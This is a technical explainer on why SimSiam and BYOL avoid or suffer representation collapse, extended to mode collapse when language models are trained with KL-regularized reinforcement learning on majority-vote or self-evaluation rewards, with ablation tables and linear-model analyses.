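Both methods send each view of an image through an encoder and then through a small network called the projector. Write $f$ for these two together and $h$ for the predictor that follows them. For two views $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same image, let $z_1 = f(x_1)$ and $p_1 = h(z_1)$, and define $z_2$ and $p_2$ in the same way. SimSiam's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\mathcal{D}(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal{D}(p_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1)),$$

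where $\mathcal{D}$ is negative cosine similarity and sg is the stop-gradient. Each training step averages the loss over a batch of images and updates $f$ and $h$ by gradient descent.

BYOL takes its targets from the EMA copy of the network, so the target for the second view is $z_2' = f_\xi(x_2)$. With bars for vectors rescaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\|\bar p_1 - \bar z_2'\|^2 = 2 - 2\,\bar p_1\cdot\bar z_2'$$

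plus the same term with the views swapped. Each step first changes the encoder, projector and predictor to lower this loss while the target weights $\xi$ stay fixed. Then the EMA update moves $\xi$ slightly toward the trained weights.

The constant solution described earlier, with a predictor that copies the shared vector, gives SimSiam its minimum loss of −1. It also gives BYOL its minimum loss of 0 if the target network outputs the same vector. Both algorithms stay at this solution once they reach it, although weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, may still move them. With the targets fixed, no change to the trained weights can lower the loss, so the gradient is zero, and BYOL's EMA update changes nothing if its two networks are identical. That leaves the question of why training that starts elsewhere doesn't end at this solution.

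### Removing one component at a time

Grill et al. removed components from BYOL one by one, and Chen and He did the same with SimSiam. Both teams trained each version on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. They then froze the encoder and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier trained with labels on its outputs. Random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

| Method | Version | Accuracy |
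|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Complete | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Predictor frozen at its random starting weights | 1.5% |
| BYOL | Complete | 72.5% |
| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2% |
| BYOL | No EMA target | 0.3% |
| BYOL | No EMA target, faster predictor | 66.5% |

The SimSiam runs lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data) and the BYOL runs 300, so the accuracies of the two methods aren't comparable.

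Chance-level accuracy doesn't prove collapse, because a run whose loss diverges also ends with it. Chen and He therefore measured how much each coordinate of the rescaled embedding varied across images. Vectors spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$ per coordinate, and constant vectors have zero. The standard deviation stayed near 0.022 with the stop-gradient but fell to zero without it, as the loss reached −1. In the run with the frozen predictor, the loss remained high, so its 1.5% accuracy reflects a failure other than collapse.

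Without its predictor, SimSiam collapses because the stop-gradient no longer changes the direction of the update. The loss is then $\frac12\mathcal{D}(z_1,\mathrm{sg}(z_2)) + \frac12\mathcal{D}(z_2,\mathrm{sg}(z_1))$. The full gradient of $\mathcal{D}(z_1,z_2)$ has one part that passes through $z_1$ and another that passes through $z_2$, and each term of the loss supplies one of these parts, scaled by $\frac12$. Their sum is half the gradient the network would get with no stop-gradient. Chen and He found that a one-sided version of the loss, which this calculation doesn't cover, also fails without a predictor.

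The EMA target can improve accuracy, but it isn't needed to avoid collapse. SimSiam avoids collapse without one. When Grill and colleagues used the current network as BYOL's target, keeping the stop-gradient, accuracy fell to 0.3%. They later found that they could drop the EMA if the predictor learned faster. They report 66.5% for this version in their main text, and Chen and He quote 66.9% from an update of the same paper, with the predictor's learning rate ten times higher.

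### Early explanations

One early suggestion was that batch normalization prevents collapse. This layer rescales each coordinate using its mean and spread over the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images. It could therefore implicitly make the comparison that contrastive methods make explicitly. *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a blog post from the AI company Imbue, reported that BYOL without batch normalization often did no better than random.

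Later experiments count against this explanation. When Chen and He removed batch normalization from SimSiam's projector and predictor, accuracy fell to 34.6%, but the model did not collapse. (The main encoder presumably kept its own normalization layers.) Without a stop-gradient, SimSiam collapsed even with all its normalization in place. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also cites Richemond and colleagues, who got BYOL to work without batch normalization.

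Grill and colleagues hypothesized instead that the collapsed solution is unstable. Suppose the predictor is always optimal for squared error. It then outputs the average target for a given online embedding, $\mathbb{E}[z' \mid z]$, and the remaining loss is the variance of $z'$ that $z$ leaves unexplained. Discarding information from $z$ can never reduce this variance, and a constant $z$ explains none of it. The gradient should therefore favour embeddings that keep information. But this argument holds only if the targets vary. If $z'$ is constant too, there is no variance to explain and nothing pushes the network away from collapse.

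Chen and He proposed that SimSiam is an approximate form of alternating optimization. Give each image $x$ its own vector $m_x$, and consider the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, m) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(T(x)) - m_x\|^2,$$

where $T$ is a random augmentation. An alternating algorithm first holds the vectors fixed and improves $\theta$. It then holds $\theta$ fixed and sets each $m_x$ to the average embedding of that image's views. SimSiam would be a rough version of this that takes one gradient step at a time and uses a single view in place of the average. The stop-gradient follows naturally, because $m_x$ is a constant while $\theta$ changes. Chen and He suggested that the predictor makes up for the missing average. As a test, they kept a running average of each image's embeddings as its target and trained without a predictor. Accuracy reached 55.0%, compared with 0.1% when they removed the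 predictor and kept no average.

Chen and He say that their hypothesis doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. If $f$ and every $m_x$ equal the same constant, the loss is zero. Each half of the exact alternating algorithm lowers this loss or leaves it unchanged, so alternating still descends a loss that collapse minimizes. They suggest informally that training might miss the constant solution because a randomly initialized network is unlikely to start with constant outputs, and because no step takes a gradient through all the vectors $m_x$ jointly. This is an explanation by the training dynamics, since it depends on the starting point and the update rule.

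Zhang and colleagues challenged the idea that the predictor substitutes for an average. The running average is on the target side, where no gradient flows, while the predictor is on the side that training adjusts. The network collapsed when they reversed the roles, so that the encoder's raw output had to match the predictor's output, and also when they put a predictor on both sides. They then removed the predictor and averaged explicitly over 10 or 25 views in the same batch. This should have worked even better than a learned substitute, but both versions collapsed. Standard SimSiam reached 66.6%, and every collapsed version reached 1%. The results are strong evidence against this interpretation of the predictor, but they don't rule out alternating optimization as a description of the stop-gradient.

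### A linear model in which both outcomes are stable

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, replaced the encoder and the predictor with matrices, which made the training dynamics simple enough to solve in part. The one-dimensional case already contains the main idea. Let an image be a number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and let its two views be $x$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, and the predictor multiplies by $p$. Half the average squared error is then

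$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p\,w\,x_1 - w\,x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,w^2\big[(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2(1+p^2)\big].$$

Consider gradient descent with very small steps and weight decay of strength $\eta$, and measure time $t$ as the number of steps times the learning rate. Without a stop-gradient,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -w\,\big[(1-p)^2 + \sigma^2(1+p^2) + \eta\big].$$

The bracket is positive, so $w$ shrinks whatever the predictor does. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the bracket is at least 1.5, and $w$ falls by a factor of at least 4.5 in each unit of time. Tian and colleagues prove a matrix version of this result, in which the encoder's weights go to zero without the stop-gradient as long as the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix corresponding to the bracket stays above some positive number. Any positive weight decay guarantees this condition, because the other terms can't be negative.

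With the stop-gradient, the $w$ in the target counts as a constant, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w\,\big[p\,(1 - (1+\sigma^2)p) - \eta\big].$$

The first term in the bracket is now positive whenever $p$ lies between 0 and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. A predictor that shrinks its input enough therefore makes the encoder grow to compensate. The earlier example, in which the predictor halves its input, is the case $p = \frac12$ with no noise and no weight decay.

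To extend this to matrices, Tian and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions. The target network is always $\tau$ times the online network (this $\tau$ is not the EMA decay rate), the data and the augmentation noise vary equally in all directions, and the predictor matrix is symmetric. They then show that, under a further condition, the predictor's principal directions come to line up with those of the embeddings. After that, each direction $j$ evolves independently. Let $s_j$ be the variance of the embedding along direction $j$, $p_j$ the predictor's multiplier there, and $\alpha$ the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. Then

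$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} = \alpha s_j\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - \eta p_j,$$

$$\frac{ds_j}{dt} = 2p_j s_j\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p_j\big] - 2\eta s_j.$$

The second equation is the one-dimensional equation for $w$, rewritten for $s = w^2$. In SimSiam, $\tau$ is always 1. In BYOL, $\tau$ is below 1 while the encoder grows quickly, because the target lags behind it, and approaches 1 as the encoder settles.

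Combining the two equations shows that the difference $s_j - p_j^2/\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\eta t}$. After enough time, $s_j$ is therefore close to $p_j^2/\alpha$, and a single equation describes each direction:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\big[\tau - (1+\sigma^2)p\big] - \eta p.$$

The right-hand side is zero at $p = 0$, which is collapse in that direction, and also at

$$p_\pm = \frac{\tau}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - \frac{4(1+\sigma^2)\,\eta}{\tau^2}}\,\right),$$

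if the number under the root is positive. Near zero, growth is proportional to $p^2$ and decay to $p$, so decay wins and $p$ falls to zero. Between $p_-$ and $p_+$, growth wins. Above $p_+$, the multiplier is too large and falls back. So 0 and $p_+$ are both stable, and the unstable point $p_-$ separates their basins of attraction.

With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.04$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.825$, so $p_- \approx 0.044$ and $p_+ \approx 0.456$. A direction that starts at 0.04 collapses, and one that starts at 0.05 grows to 0.456. Both points depend on the weight decay $\eta$, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the value used here gives the same weight decay per step (0.0004) as Tian and colleagues used in their image experiments.

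| Weight decay $\eta$ | Starts below this collapse | Other starts end at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.362 |
| 0.12 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| above 0.125 | all collapse | none |

The general threshold is $\eta = \tau^2/\big(4(1+\sigma^2)\big)$. Above it, every start leads to collapse even with the stop-gradient and predictor in place.

The boundary at 0.044 applies to directions that already satisfy $s = p^2/\alpha$, but other directions can behave differently. With $\alpha = 1$ and the predictor starting at 0, a direction following the two full equations grows if $w$ starts at 0.1 and collapses if $w$ starts at 0.03. The larger encoder weight raises $p$ quickly enough to get past the region where decay exceeds growth.

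Without weight decay, any small positive $p$ on the curve $s = p^2/\alpha$ grows, so it is weight decay that makes collapse attract nearby positive starting values of $p$ in the reduced equation. Weight decay also helps by making the encoder lose its dependence on its starting values and follow the predictor. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, BYOL with a linear predictor reached 74.5% accuracy with weight decay and 70.6% without it.

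The model also explains why BYOL works with a faster predictor. Without weight decay, every direction that starts with $s > p^2/\alpha$ avoids collapse, and a larger $\alpha$ makes that condition easier to meet. But if $\alpha$ is too large, the predictor adapts while the encoder hardly changes.

### Testing the linear model on real networks

Tian and colleagues tested their predictions by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, with BYOL on STL-10. Some eigenvalues of the embedding's correlation matrix grew while others shrank toward zero, as their model predicts if some directions start inside the basin of collapse and others outside it. Since each direction can collapse separately, the model may also explain the partial collapse that Li and colleagues measured in SimSiam.

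The same paper also introduces DirectPred, which computes a linear predictor from the embeddings instead of training one. It sets each multiplier $p_j$ to roughly $\sqrt{s_j}$, based on the relation $s = p^2/\alpha$. On ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a trained linear one.

A variant of DirectPred comes closest to directly testing the basins. Tian and colleagues set $p_j = \sqrt{\max(s_j - c,\,0)}$, so the multiplier is zero for every direction whose variance is below $c$. In the model, only weight decay then acts on those directions, so they shrink. With $c = 0.1$, average accuracy on STL-10 fell from 76.8% to 46.6% and varied widely between runs. Tian and colleagues think many weak directions got trapped in the collapsed basin, but they inferred this from the accuracy.

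The importance of the EMA target depended on the predictor. With an ordinary linear predictor on STL-10, removing the EMA lowered accuracy only from 74.5% to 72.9%. With a symmetric one, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 36.6%. In the model, the directions of a symmetric predictor may fail to line up with those of the embeddings early in training if $\tau$ is 1 from the start. A lagging target or a faster predictor relaxes the condition for alignment, and raising the predictor's learning rate did make the symmetric version work without an EMA. The drawback of a lagging target is that it lowers the weight-decay threshold until it catches up, from 0.125 to about 0.031 if $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\sigma^2$ is 1.

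The linear model leaves out the normalization used in BYOL and SimSiam. It uses plain squared error, so the encoder can reach the minimum by shrinking its weights to zero. BYOL and SimSiam rescale every embedding to length 1, so shrinking the whole encoder doesn't change their loss. Full collapse in these methods means that all images share one nonzero vector. The linear model can't represent this because its data average zero and it has no constant term. It is therefore a better model of how single directions disappear than of how all embeddings gather at one point.

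### The part that all embeddings share

To study that shared vector, Zhang and colleagues split each rescaled embedding into the average over the batch, $o$, and a remainder $r$ specific to the image. In full collapse, $o$ has length 1 and every $r$ is zero. If the loss simply pulls an embedding toward the embedding of the same image's other view, $o + r_b$, it pushes every embedding in the common direction $o$. When Zhang and colleagues trained on each part of the gradient separately, the part along $o$ made the average larger and the image-specific part made it smaller.

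To find what opposes this push in SimSiam, they compared it with a version that has a predictor on both sides, which collapses. The only difference is the target, which is $z_b$ in SimSiam and $h(z_b)$ in the other version. They conclude that the difference between these two targets pushes embeddings away from the shared vector and reduces the correlation between coordinates. A predictor consisting only of a bias, a learned vector added to every embedding, was enough to prevent collapse. This supports their explanation, because such a predictor can act only through the part that all embeddings share.

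The result was similar with a simple contrastive loss, which pushes each embedding away from that of a random other image. The network reached 47.4% without collapsing when trained with only the average part of that push, but it collapsed when trained with only the image-specific part.

In *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) extended this to many methods, arguing that all of them implicitly keep the average embedding small. They estimate SimSiam's next loss as roughly the squared shift of the average embedding between steps, because the predictor has just learned to map one view to the other. A large shift therefore raises the loss, which helps keep the average small because it starts near zero in a randomly initialized network. In BYOL, they attribute this effect mainly to the EMA target.

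This explains why the average might grow slowly, but it doesn't show that growth stops. A limit on each step still allows a large total shift over hundreds of thousands of steps. The derivation also assumes that the predictor is almost perfect and insensitive to small changes in its input. Any claim that all these methods implicitly minimize a common objective can only be approximate for BYOL and SimSiam, because Ponce and colleagues proved that the updates in these two methods are not, in general, the gradient of any smooth function.

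### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Tian and colleagues called the predictor and the stop-gradient absolutely essential, which holds for the standard versions of BYOL and SimSiam. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) describes an exception, in which a rule chooses which side of each pair gets the stop-gradient so that the updates implicitly push different images apart. With this rule, both BYOL and SimSiam avoided collapse even without a predictor, although accuracy was still higher with one. The stop-gradient can therefore prevent collapse when combined with either a predictor or a comparison between images.

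*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) argues that collapse is unstable in a broader class of networks. The proof assumes that the gradient of the prediction error doesn't vanish as the embeddings approach collapse. The paper justifies this assumption with the lag of BYOL's target and the inexactness of SimSiam's predictor. It adds that even an optimal predictor can only output the average target for a given input, so some error remains.

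The last step is doubtful. An optimal predictor's error can't exceed the spread of the targets, which goes to zero as all embeddings approach one vector. The assumption fails in Tian and colleagues' model, where the push away from zero fades faster than weight decay does. So the instability result may hold while the target or predictor lags by a fixed amount, but it doesn't show that collapse is always unstable.

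*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) studies what drives collapse by removing the network and training the embeddings directly. Each class $i$ has a learned label vector $v_i$, and the loss pulls the embeddings of its samples toward that vector. If every sample belongs clearly to one class, the classes stay apart. Collapse occurs when a fraction $r$ of the samples, which Yao and colleagues call frustrated, has to match all the label vectors at once. These samples slowly pull the label vectors together, at a rate proportional to $r$.

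This creates two stages of training. In small image networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. Similarly, without augmentation noise and weight decay, the linear model's full-gradient equation becomes $dw/dt = -w(1-p)^2$, and training can settle at $p = 1$ with $w$ above zero. In both models, without weight decay, the full gradient leads to collapse because some of the data can't be matched exactly.

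Yao and colleagues then added a shared matrix $W$, which works like a linear predictor, and a stop-gradient. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of the clear samples in class $i$, $s$ that of the frustrated samples, and $\bar v$ the average label. At a resting point where $W$ is invertible,

$$Wu_i = v_i, \qquad Ws = \bar v, \qquad Wv_i = (1-r)u_i + rs.$$

Multiplying the last equation by $W$ gives $W^2 v_i = (1-r)v_i + r\bar v$. Averaging over the classes gives $W^2\bar v = \bar v$, and subtracting leaves

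$$W^2(v_i - \bar v) = (1-r)(v_i - \bar v).$$

Classes can therefore stay apart in directions where $W^2$ multiplies by $1-r$. If a tenth of the samples are frustrated, $W$ must multiply vectors in those directions by about $0.949$ or $-0.949$. If $W$ is the identity, the equation becomes $v_i - \bar v = 0.9\,(v_i - \bar v)$, which is true only when all the labels coincide. With full gradients, a similar calculation shows that classes could stay apart only if a matrix whose eigenvalues never exceed 1 in magnitude had an eigenvalue above 1, so collapse is the only resting point for any $r$ above zero.

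As in the linear model, directions survive only if the predictor shrinks its input, but here the shrinking is caused by frustrated samples rather than augmentation noise. The calculation shows that non-collapsed resting points exist, but not that training reaches them. Yao and colleagues tested this in simulations, and the labels typically settled at a nonzero distance from each other. The eigenvalues of $W^2$ clustered near 1 and $1-r$, as predicted, but some ended near 0, so those runs lost directions, which the calculation had assumed would not happen.

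On MNIST, a network trained with the stop-gradient kept its high accuracy for all 200 epochs, while accuracy eventually fell without it. The loss never got as low with the stop-gradient as without it. Yao and colleagues caution that this was a single run of limited length, and that the randomness of training batches can still cause rare collapses, especially in very long runs.

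## Does the KL-regularized optimum still protect when the reward is the model's own agreement?

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum assumes a fixed reward, but a majority-vote reward changes as the voting model changes. If the model answers "0" more often, "0" gets more votes and more reward. The reward from self-evaluation, in which a model grades its own answers, changes during training for the same reason. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy can move from the reference, but there may no longer be a single best policy for training to approach.

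### A target that depends on the policy

Write $r_\pi(y)$ for the reward that response $y$ earns when the current policy is $\pi$. Training software samples responses, computes their rewards, and treats those rewards as plain numbers when it takes gradients, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the reward. Each step therefore moves the policy toward the optimum for the current reward. The step also changes the reward, so the optimum moves too. A policy that still gives every response some probability can come to rest only where it equals its own target:

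$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_\pi(y)/\beta}}{Z_\pi}.$$

With a fixed reward, the right-hand side doesn't contain $\pi$, so it gives the optimum directly. With the agreement reward, $\pi$ appears on both sides, and the equation can have several solutions. Each solution is the unique optimum for the reward it generates.

If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the earlier limits on how far the optimum can move from the reference still hold at every solution.

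### Two answers and two stable solutions

A small illustration, not a published result, shows how several solutions arise. A question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of one half. The reward for an answer is the probability that the current policy gives it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train with nearly this reward in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They sample eight responses to each question and reward each response by the share of sampled answers that match its own, plus a bonus for correct formatting.

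Let $m$ be the probability of A minus the probability of B. The two rewards also differ by $m$, so the policy is at rest when

$$\log\frac{1+m}{1-m} = \frac{m}{\beta}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m = \tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2\beta}\right).$$

The even split, $m = 0$, always satisfies this equation. For small $m$, the right-hand side is about $m/(2\beta)$. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, that is less than $m$, and the penalty pulls any small lead back to zero. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, a small lead grows until the policy reaches one of two stable solutions. At $\beta = 0.25$, these are $m \approx \pm 0.958$, so the policy gives one answer about 98% of the time. That answer is whichever one started ahead, even if the initial split was only 51:49.

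If the reference favours one answer, its log odds are added to $m/\beta$ in the first equation. The less likely answer can still dominate in a stable solution, as long as its reference probability isn't too low.

| Beta | Larger share at each stable solution, even reference | Reference probability an answer needs to be able to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 85.5% | 46% |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 26% |
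| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.23% |
| 0.01 | over 99.999% | about $2\times10^{-41}$ |

A strict majority vote produces two solutions even more readily. With a very large number of votes, the leading answer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, no matter how small the lead is. An answer can keep its lead if the reference odds against it are less than $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1, which is about 22,000 to 1 at a beta of 0.1. With an even reference, two solutions exist at every beta, although both stay close to the reference when beta is large.

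*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* predicts that majority voting makes the policy certain of one answer. In this example, the policy reaches certainty only in the limit as beta goes to zero. But even at a beta of 0.1 with an even reference, it gives the other answer only about once in 22,000 samples.

Training usually starts at the reference, where the KL penalty is zero and the more likely answer has the higher reward, so that answer's probability rises. In the earlier example, the reference answers "12" with probability 0.9 and "0" with probability 0.1. If beta is 0.1, the boundary between the two basins of attraction is at a probability of about 36% for "12", so a run that starts at 90% and follows the exact gradient never ends at "0". For a single question, the expected outcome is that the model becomes certain of the answer it already preferred, whether or not it is right. This is mode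 collapse, and full collapse would require more than this example contains.

### Comparison with BYOL's basins

The starting point also decides between two stable outcomes in Tian and colleagues' linear model of BYOL. Weight decay in that model pulls toward the collapsed solution, and enough of it makes training collapse from every starting point. The KL penalty, by contrast, pulls toward the reference, so above a beta of 0.5 the two-answer example has only one solution, which keeps the reference's preference between the answers. The penalty also bounds how far a solution can be from the reference, whereas BYOL has no fixed model to measure that distance from.

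The stop-gradient also matters less here than in SimSiam. In the two-answer example, differentiating through the reward as well would double its push, and two stable solutions would exist at any beta below 1 instead of below 0.5. Removing the stop-gradient therefore only strengthens an existing tendency to collapse, whereas in SimSiam it reverses the direction of the push.

Nor do the updates in the example lack an objective, as those of BYOL and SimSiam generally do. They climb the function

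$$\tfrac12\sum_y \pi(y)^2 - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

which has two peaks when two stable solutions exist. With an uneven reference, the higher peak belongs to the answer that the reference prefers, so the optimum still gives some protection against the other answer. A gradient method that starts on the wrong side never benefits from it.

### Freezing the labels

Fixing the labels before training removes the extra solutions. Suppose a frozen copy of the starting model answers each question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the whole run. The reward then no longer depends on the policy, so each question has a unique optimum again. Full collapse loses its perfect score too, because always answering "0" earns a reward only on questions with the label "0". Many labels may be wrong, of course, and the optimum will reproduce those errors.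 (A teacher that moves slowly is an intermediate case, which a later section covers.)

A frozen measure of confidence has the same effect. Let the reward be the log-probability that the reference gives to the response, $r(y) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

This is a power distribution, from which the 2026 paper *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* takes its title. It is sharper than the reference, but only by a fixed amount. If the reference gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40%, the optimum at a beta of 0.5 raises both to the third power and rescales them to 77% and 23%. Longer training moves the policy toward these probabilities but not past them.

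Now replace the reference's log-probability with the current policy's. The score becomes

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi(y)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)].$$

If the reward is the policy's own current log-probability and beta is below 1, the KL-regularized objective is a convex function of the probabilities, so its maximum is a policy that always gives the same response. At a beta of 0.5, a policy that starts at 60:40 between two responses moves toward always giving the first. If the first response's probability falls below 40%, the policy moves toward always giving the second. With the same penalty and beta, the policy would settle at 77% for the first response if the reward used the starting policy's fixed log-probability, so whether it keeps any variety depends only on whose log-probability the reward uses.

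### Why one answer can spread to every question

Training a neural network on one question also affects its answers to others. Ye and colleagues model each answer's logit, the score before conversion to a probability, as a term that depends on the question plus a bias for that answer that all questions share. When "0" wins the vote on some questions, the update raises its bias. This makes "0" more likely on every question, so it wins more votes in the next batch. Correct answers mostly differ from question to question, so the updates that favour them raise many different biases a little, while the updates that favour an answer that wins on many questions all raise the same bias.

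The argument assumes that one answer already wins more often than others across the batch, and it holds the other scores fixed, so it identifies a feedback loop but doesn't prove that every run enters it. It does explain how an answer can gain on questions where the reference hardly ever gives it, which the single-question example does not.

This kind of collapse also adds little to the KL penalty. For a language model, the divergence is a sum over the tokens of a response. Ye and colleagues point out that changing the whole chain of reasoning adds to the penalty at every step, while changing the final answer adds to it at only a few tokens. A majority vote depends only on the final answer, so changing the answer gains reward with the smallest increase in penalty. In their majority-vote runs, the divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning. The science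 model that calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0 fits this account, since its reasoning had stayed sensible.

The KL penalty for collapse is small. Suppose the reference would end its response to each question with "0" once in a million samples. A policy that collapses to answering "0" every time then has a divergence of about 13.8 from the reference. Ye and colleagues used a beta of 0.005, which makes the penalty 0.069. Rahman and colleagues used 0.001, which makes it 0.014. If perfect agreement earns a reward of 1, the collapsed policy scores 0.931 or 0.986 after the penalty.

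A policy that always gave each question's most common answer would score nearly 1, slightly higher than the collapsed policy, so the collapsed policy still isn't the optimum. But a model that samples hundreds of tokens of reasoning will sometimes make mistakes, and then its answers won't all agree. If its average agreement can't get above 98.6%, the collapsed policy scores higher at a beta of 0.001. The penalty therefore favours a good policy only if the network can represent one that is almost perfectly consistent.

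GRPO, which both sets of experiments use, weakens the KL penalty further. It divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When seven of eight responses agree, that standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the gap between the majority's reward and the other response's. GRPO doesn't rescale the KL term, so the effective beta close to consensus is roughly a third of its stated value.

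When all eight responses agree, their rewards are equal and the reward gives no gradient. Ye and colleagues conclude that a fully collapsed policy is absorbing, meaning training can't leave it. Their proof omits the gradient of the KL penalty, which doesn't depend on the vote and would return some probability to the other answers. The omission hardly matters at their settings, because a user would still regard the policy as collapsed with the penalty included. With the usual divergence, a beta of 0.005 and a reward gap of 1, the reward and penalty balance once the odds of any other answer have fallen by a factor of $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. If GRPO's estimator follows the forward divergence, as GX-Chen and colleagues suggest, two answers that start out equally likely would settle at about 99.75% and 0.25%.

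### What happened in long runs

Experiments with label-free rewards have used quite different KL settings. Yang, Xia and colleagues (*From the Inside Out*, 2026) used majority voting for test-time training, in which a model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. Rentschler and Roberts (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, 2026) asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward.

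| Experiment | Model and data | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B, 1,024 science questions | 0.001, fixed reference | Gains, then collapse after 500 steps |
| Ye and colleagues, majority vote | Three models with up to 7 billion parameters, 7,500 mathematics problems | 0.005 | Often early gains, then the same answer across batches |
| Yang and colleagues, majority vote | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 competition problems | Included in the objective | Agreement reaches its ceiling and accuracy levels off near step 125 |
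| Rentschler and Roberts, self-evaluation | Qwen3-4B-Base, GSM8K school mathematics | None in the loss or listed settings | Accuracy above 90%, then a sharp fall while reward rises |

In the first two rows, a small KL penalty to a fixed model (a beta of 0.001 or 0.005) didn't prevent collapse when the reward came from the model's own votes. Both groups also trained with the same penalty and a fixed, accurate reward based on correct answers, and those runs did not collapse in this way. Neither group tried a range of betas with majority voting, so we can't tell from their results whether a much larger beta would have prevented collapse.

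The timing of the first collapse is a little unclear. Rahman and colleagues say every run lasted 496 updates, yet they date the collapse to after step 500 and take their example of "0" answers from step 846. They must have extended that run, although they don't explain it. At 64 questions per step, 846 steps are about 53 passes through the 1,024 questions. Ye and colleagues trained for six passes, or roughly 350 steps, and extended some runs to ten passes, with three times the learning rate of Rahman and colleagues. Their longer majority-vote run ended with almost zero accuracy, high agreement and a low KL divergence.

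In that last combination, the divergence was a poor warning sign. It was low even though the model no longer behaved like the reference, because the change was concentrated in a few tokens. The change was easier to detect with a reward for self-certainty, which measures how confident the model is over the whole response, because the divergence spiked as the text turned into overconfident repetition. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty failed in every setting they tried. Even a mathematics-specialized model that remained stable under majority voting saw its performance collapse after about 200 steps.

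The result from Yang and colleagues looks more like the single-question example than like full collapse. With majority voting as the reward, the model became consistent much faster than with correct answers, and its accuracy then stopped improving. Majority voting raised average accuracy on the AIME problems from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training on the correct answers raised it to 62.7%, but this is an upper limit because those were the test answers themselves. We would expect this pattern if the model settles on an early majority answer for each question and wrong majorities become as stable as right ones.

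Results from Ye and colleagues show mode collapse directly. They ran test-time training with majority voting on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Before training, 6.9% of the answers were correct, and 23.3% of the problems had at least one correct answer. After training, both figures were 6.67%, which means the model got two problems right in all 16 samples and never solved the other 28.

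Most of the drop in this model's average came from reduced variety in its answers, which leaves fewer chances to find a correct one. The average combines single-sample accuracy with the chance that at least one of several samples is right, and single-sample accuracy rose on three of the five benchmarks, including from 68.8% to 85.8% on GSM8K. Ye and colleagues interpret the lower average as convergence on wrong answers, but that is only part of the explanation.

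The starting model affected the outcome, as expected if there are several basins. Majority voting produced no meaningful improvement when Rahman and colleagues started from Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. It worked best when they first trained the base version of that model on more mathematical text and then on worked reasoning. The same extra text followed by training on final solutions alone didn't help. But a better starting model also votes for the right answer more often, so we can't tell from these results whether the benefit came from a safer starting point or a more accurate reward. Ye and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model avoided immediate collapse under majority voting but still deteriorated late in training, so a strong start may only delay the decline.

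Training with majority voting can work about as well as training with correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 67.8% accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, with a majority-vote method and 67.4% with GRPO using correct answers. Both results come from the end of ordinary training, which may be too short for late collapse to appear.

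### Self-evaluation and a few true answers

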